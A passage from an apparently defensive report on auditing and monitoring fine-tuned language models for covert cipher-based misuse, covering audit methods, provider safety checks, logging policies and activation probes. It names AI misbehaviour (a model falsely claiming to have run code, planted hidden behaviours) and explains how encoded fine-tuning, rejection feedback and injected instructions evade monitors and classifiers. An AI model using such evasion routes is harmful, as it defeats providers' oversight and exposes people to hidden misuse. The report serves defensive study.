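| Activation probe | 66.4% | 45.0% | 50.9% | 47.1% |
| Standard adapter | 71.6% | 47.0% | 52.7% | 43.6% |
| New adapter | 72.6% | 56.3% | 60.6% | 51.9% |

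The new adapter beat the standard one in every column, but on new categories with Gemma it was barely better than always giving the same answer. When the categories were new but the models had been part of the training, a simple probe did better on average than either adapter. Unlike a probe, though, an adapter can also describe what changed.

Yoshida and colleagues did not test ciphers, and their labelling method would be a problem for models that use them. They judge whether a model has become riskier by sending it plain-language test requests. A covertly fine-tuned model refuses these, so their method would label it "largely unchanged" or even "safer". An adapter trained on such labels could learn to reproduce the result of a test that the customer had already evaded.

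### Tests that need no trigger

Another approach is to train the suspect model a little further and see how fast it learns. If a model already has a behaviour under some hidden condition, it should need less training to show that behaviour everywhere. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train the model briefly on open examples of the behaviour while letting only a fraction of the trainable weights change. They then compute

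R = (behaviour score after training a fraction of the weights) / (behaviour score after training all of them)

An R near 1 means a small change was enough to bring out the behaviour. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for instance, sometimes falsely claims to have run code, but only in response to unusual prompts. When Kane and colleagues let 5% of the weights change, R was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which anybody had found in the model. The method also distinguished five models with planted behaviours from matching controls, which ten prompting techniques had failed to do.

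Kane and colleagues did not test ciphers, and their method would probably work less well on them. The auditor would have to train the model on examples of answering harmful requests. Ordinary models also learn to answer such requests very quickly (ten examples were enough to undo GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards), so a covertly fine-tuned model might not stand out. Harmless fine-tuning can also weaken refusals, which would make the two kinds of model even harder to tell apart. The study included no realistic audit to compare the method with others.

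Some newer methods compare the fine-tuned model directly with the original, which a provider always has. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a way to search a model's activations for conditional behaviour without knowing in advance what that behaviour is. The search generates no text, so the auditor does not have to produce harmful answers to find the problem. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviours using Model Diffing* presents one technique that isolates the dominant direction in which fine-tuning changed the weights, and another that amplifies the differences between the two models' predictions during text generation. These methods do not require the auditor to guess the code, but like the probes for planted secrets, they do not solve the baseline problem.

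### Using an audit after release

A provider can't reject every flagged model if only 5% of the alarms are real, but it can use the audit to decide where to concentrate later monitoring. In the example with 100,000 jobs, the audit flags about 1% of the models, and these include 56% of the malicious ones. A flagged model has a 5.3% chance of being malicious, about 120 times the 0.044% chance for an unflagged one. The provider could therefore set a lower threshold for its activation probe on flagged models. Passing the audit is much weaker evidence than being flagged, since it only reduces the chance that a model is malicious from 0.1% to 0.044%.

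The details of an audit report can be more useful than its score. In the Kashmiri case, the agent recommended retraining the model or adding safety filters for Kashmiri. One suggestion in the report on the protein model was to watch for questions about toxicity and weapons. If an audit finds a code that seems to serve an innocent purpose, the provider can release the model and decode every output before running the usual content filter on the plain text. This doesn't affect the customer's use of the model.

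*Watch the Weights* offers a way to follow up when the audit has found a change but not its trigger. The method identifies the main directions in which fine-tuning altered the weights, then measures how strongly the model's activations point along them while customers use the model. If no canary query triggered a behaviour, this monitoring could still reveal it the first time the customer uses that behaviour. Egler and colleagues left monitoring of live traffic to future work, so it is unclear how much adding it to the audit would improve their detection rates.

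Providers can also keep the training files and repeat old audits with better models, which may be able to read codes that earlier models could not. A fine-tuned model that passed its first audit may then fail a later one, but by then the customer may have had months to use it.

### Codes an auditor cannot infer

An agent that reads training examples one at a time covers very little of a large file. If 1% of the examples are harmful and the agent reads 20 at random, there is an 18% chance that the sample includes a harmful one. The summary tool covers the whole file, and it enabled the agent to catch the model whose training file contained ten planted examples. But a smaller model writes the summary, and it can pass on only the examples it identifies as suspicious.

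Reading every example is not enough to detect a message hidden in the choice between two harmless phrasings, because no single example looks coded. Egler and colleagues expect their agent to miss this subtler steganography, as well as triggers based on a topic or meaning rather than a fixed phrase.

The lists of numbers are difficult in a different way, because they contain no message for the auditor to decode. Their effect depends on the model that wrote them and the model that learns from them. In one audit the agent gave this attack a risk score of 6, even though the fine-tuned model had answered fewer harmful test requests than the original (4.33% against 5.33%). When the agent did catch the attack, it was often because the wording of the prompts resembled a known trick. Detection based on that resemblance is unlikely to work reliably on other files.

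A training file can also contain text meant for the auditor. Halawi and colleagues warned in 2024 that a model checking a customer's data for codes might follow instructions hidden in that data. Egler and colleagues tried to distract their auditing agent and failed, but they think a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

Refusing to train on files the auditor can't interpret would not stop a code hidden in fluent prose, because the auditor would not know the prose had a second meaning.

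## What providers do in practice

OpenAI is closing the fine-tuning service that Halawi and colleagues attacked, but Microsoft and Google still let customers tune some models. All three companies publish descriptions of how they look for misuse. These descriptions mostly cover harmful content that a classifier can read, and encoding the content hides it from the classifier.

### Which models customers can still tune

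OpenAI stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers on May 7, 2026. On July 2 it also excluded organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start training jobs until January 6, 2027. On January 14, OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and every fine-tuned version of them, so a model trained on the last day will normally run for about a week. In August, OpenAI's *Model optimization* also listed GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini, a small reasoning model, as available for fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for both.

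Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own cloud and sets its own terms. In May 2026 it opened reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5, a model from August 2025, to a restricted group of customers. It also plans to keep customised versions of GPT-4o running until March 31, 2027, for customers who signed up in time. Microsoft's April 2026 fine-tuning guide also lists several open-weight models, including Llama 3.3 70B.

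Google Cloud's guide *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* uses Gemini 3.5 Flash in its examples. By late November, Google Cloud was offering the newer Gemini 4 Neon on the same platform for security work. Access to tuning may be narrower than the guide implies. In June 2026, a customer called Dev_Team1 understood that access was restricted and asked Google for permission to tune Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, in a post titled *Allowlist request*.

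Tessl, a software company, reported in 2026 that businesses could still fine-tune Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service. The report is secondhand and gives few details about which Claude models are available or what Amazon checks. Anyone can also download an open-weight model and fine-tune it on their own computer without any provider checks.

The move towards reinforcement fine-tuning changes what a provider can inspect. In supervised fine-tuning, the customer uploads example answers, which may reveal a code. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model writes its own answers, and a grader rewards the better ones. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* describe a preview of this method for Gemini, in which the grader can be a Python program or another model. An auditor would have to examine the grader as well as the prompts, and could also read the answers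 the model writes during training. Egler and colleagues' auditing agent learned codes from files of example answers, so its detection rates may not apply to this kind of training.

### Checks before release

OpenAI tests each finished model in 13 categories of harm, including violence, hate and advice on committing crimes. Each category has a pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks the model if too many examples in any category fail.

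According to a 2025 version of Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, Microsoft scans the data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm before training, and stops the job if it finds anything above a set severity. After training, it simulates conversations with the model and looks for the same four kinds of harm, which do not clearly include phishing emails.

Google's tuning guide includes an optional evaluation, set up by the customer, that scores qualities such as fluency. The guide's steps for creating a tuning job do not include a safety check, though Google may run one without listing it.

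Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft mentions testing models with prompts written in the customer's own secret code, so a covertly fine-tuned model could pass their checks unless they do more than they describe. In 2025, Egler and colleagues trained eight attack models through OpenAI's service and were able to query all of them, which suggests that the models passed the checks running at the time.

Both companies tell customers which categories a rejected model failed. This helps honest customers fix their data, but a malicious customer also learns something from each rejection. A provider could reduce this risk by having a person review customers who resubmit many times.

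Some customers complain that the checks reject legitimate work. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, describes a job that Microsoft stopped because the data contained violence. The organisation needed those examples to build a classifier. It had permission to change its content filters after release, but Microsoft does not let customers change the thresholds for the training checks.

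OpenAI's customers report similar problems. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer says that OpenAI rejected clean data as unsafe without explaining why. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another reports that a model failed the safety checks even though an earlier model trained on the same dataset with the same settings had passed. Someone replied that OpenAI had since released an update to prevent this. These complaints are unverified and don't show how often the checks make mistakes, but the second suggests that a result can depend on when the customer submits the job.

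### Monitoring and logging after release

Once a model is in use, Microsoft filters prompts and answers as they pass through the service, whether the model is customised or standard. A second system looks for patterns of abuse over time. Microsoft says this system considers how often a customer's text contains harmful content, how severe that content is and whether the behaviour seems intentional, as when the customer repeatedly tries to get around safeguards. An AI model usually reviews the flagged text, and a person may review it if the model's confidence is too low. Microsoft then emails the customer, who can usually explain or fix the problem before losing access.

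This process combines evidence from many messages, but that evidence is mainly the output of content classifiers, so messages that the classifiers score as harmless add nothing.

Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes filters on live traffic, some of which customers can adjust. What the companies store for later investigation depends on the model and the customer's contract:

| Service | What the company may store | Exceptions |
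|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Prompts and answers for human review, which staff can open only after a flag | Approved customers can end storage and human review |
| Google, most models | Prompts, for up to 90 days, after a classifier flags suspicious activity | Customers with a master agreement are exempt by default, and others can apply |
| Google, Claude Fable and Mythos | All prompts and answers, for up to 30 days | An exemption may not be possible |

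The rules for Claude Fable and Mythos would be most useful against codes, because investigators could examine a month of text that no classifier had flagged. However, Google Cloud applies these rules only to Anthropic's models, and its tuning guide covers Gemini. Google's fullest logs may therefore not cover any model that a customer has tuned.

Privacy promises also limit what a provider can do with an audit. Microsoft records only whether a customised model passed its safety test, so it couldn't use the details to decide which models to watch more closely. Customers can delete their training files and models at any time, which would prevent a better auditor from examining them later. Microsoft also separates the text it stores for human review by customer and by region. This protects customers but would make it harder to find one whose outputs differ from those of similar businesses.

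Customers have good reasons to want these protections. A hospital may have no right to let Microsoft's staff read its patients' records, and a drug company may want to keep its protein designs secret. Microsoft acknowledges that detection may be less accurate without human review. Accuracy could fall most for the drug company, because an automated monitor may be unable to tell an unusual protein sequence from a coded message.

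### Activation probes in production

Google has published the most detailed account of activation probes in a commercial service. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, January 2026) reports that its findings informed probes that Google now uses to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The main experiments use prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes examine only the input, and the paper leaves probes on the output to future work.

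Monitors have difficulty with cyberattacks because harmful requests closely resemble the questions security staff ask when defending a network. Long prompts are also difficult because a simple probe averages its scores across all tokens, so a short harmful passage may barely raise the average. If 20 tokens score 5 and the other 9,980 score 0, the average is only 0.01.

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected takes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and uses the highest result. In this example it would score 5. Researchers working on Anthropic's classifiers had earlier proposed a running average, which gives half the weight to the newest token and half to the previous average:

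new average = 0.5 · (score of the newest token) + 0.5 · (previous average)

The score for the whole text is the highest value the running average reaches. After four harmful tokens in a row, each scoring 5, that average is already 4.7. Training a probe directly on long prompts gave similar results but cost more than ten times as much.

Having an equally capable model read every prompt could double the cost of the service. The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model monitor. The best probes performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro did as monitors.

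The two monitors can also be combined, with the probe deciding the clear cases and sending the uncertain ones to Flash. When the probe sent 8% of prompts to Flash, the combination had a lower error rate than either monitor alone, although the uncertainty was large. A cheaper version also had a lower error rate than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of Flash's cost. Kramár and colleagues use a weighted error rate that counts false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily, so these results do not show what share of attacks the system would catch.

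This arrangement could fail on a coded request even if the probe detects something. Flash makes the final decision on uncertain cases, and the text it receives may look like an innocent verse. The probe uses activations from a model that has learned the code, so a provider that expects codes should investigate when the two disagree instead of always accepting Flash's decision.

The nine error measures in the main experiments cover different kinds of prompt, including long documents, multi-turn conversations and attempts to get around safeguards. None covers changes to the model's weights, which customers make when they fine-tune it. Research on open models suggests that a probe can keep working after a model learns a cipher, but Google's results do not show whether its own probes would. Kramár and colleagues also say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt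 to them.

Work on Anthropic's classifiers has been cited as further evidence that probes can detect misuse with little compute. The work provides evidence about compute use and prompt-based attacks, but it does not establish how well the classifiers would handle a customer's coded messages.

### Delay and cost

A second language model or a paraphraser delays every answer it processes. A provider can avoid the delay by analysing stored text later, but only if its privacy terms allow storage, and by then the customer already has the answer.

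Microsoft charges an hourly fee for each customised model in service, even when nobody uses it, and takes the model out of service after 15 days without use. These policies probably limit how many models need monitoring at once.

Fine-tuning may shift a probe's scores, so the provider might also have to set a new threshold for each customised model. Setting a threshold that keeps false alarms very rare would require thousands of harmless prompts that resemble the customer's real requests. The provider may have promised not to store those requests, and a malicious customer could supply misleading examples.

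### Why a lack of reports would prove little

A customer who taught a model a code for criminal purposes would have no reason to tell anyone, and the provider might never find out. Even a provider that found out could close the account without publishing the case, or report it publicly as ordinary misuse without mentioning a code.

Suppose 20 customers use such codes in a year. If providers have a 5% chance of catching each one and publish half of the cases they catch, each customer has a 2.5% chance of appearing in a public report. The chance that none of them appears is 0.975²⁰, or about 60%, so a year without reports would be only weak evidence against this amount of misuse.

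A provider could produce better evidence by planting coded messages in its own traffic and measuring how many its monitors find. If the monitors found most of the planted messages but no real ones, the provider would have good reason to think that customers rarely use the kinds of code it tested.
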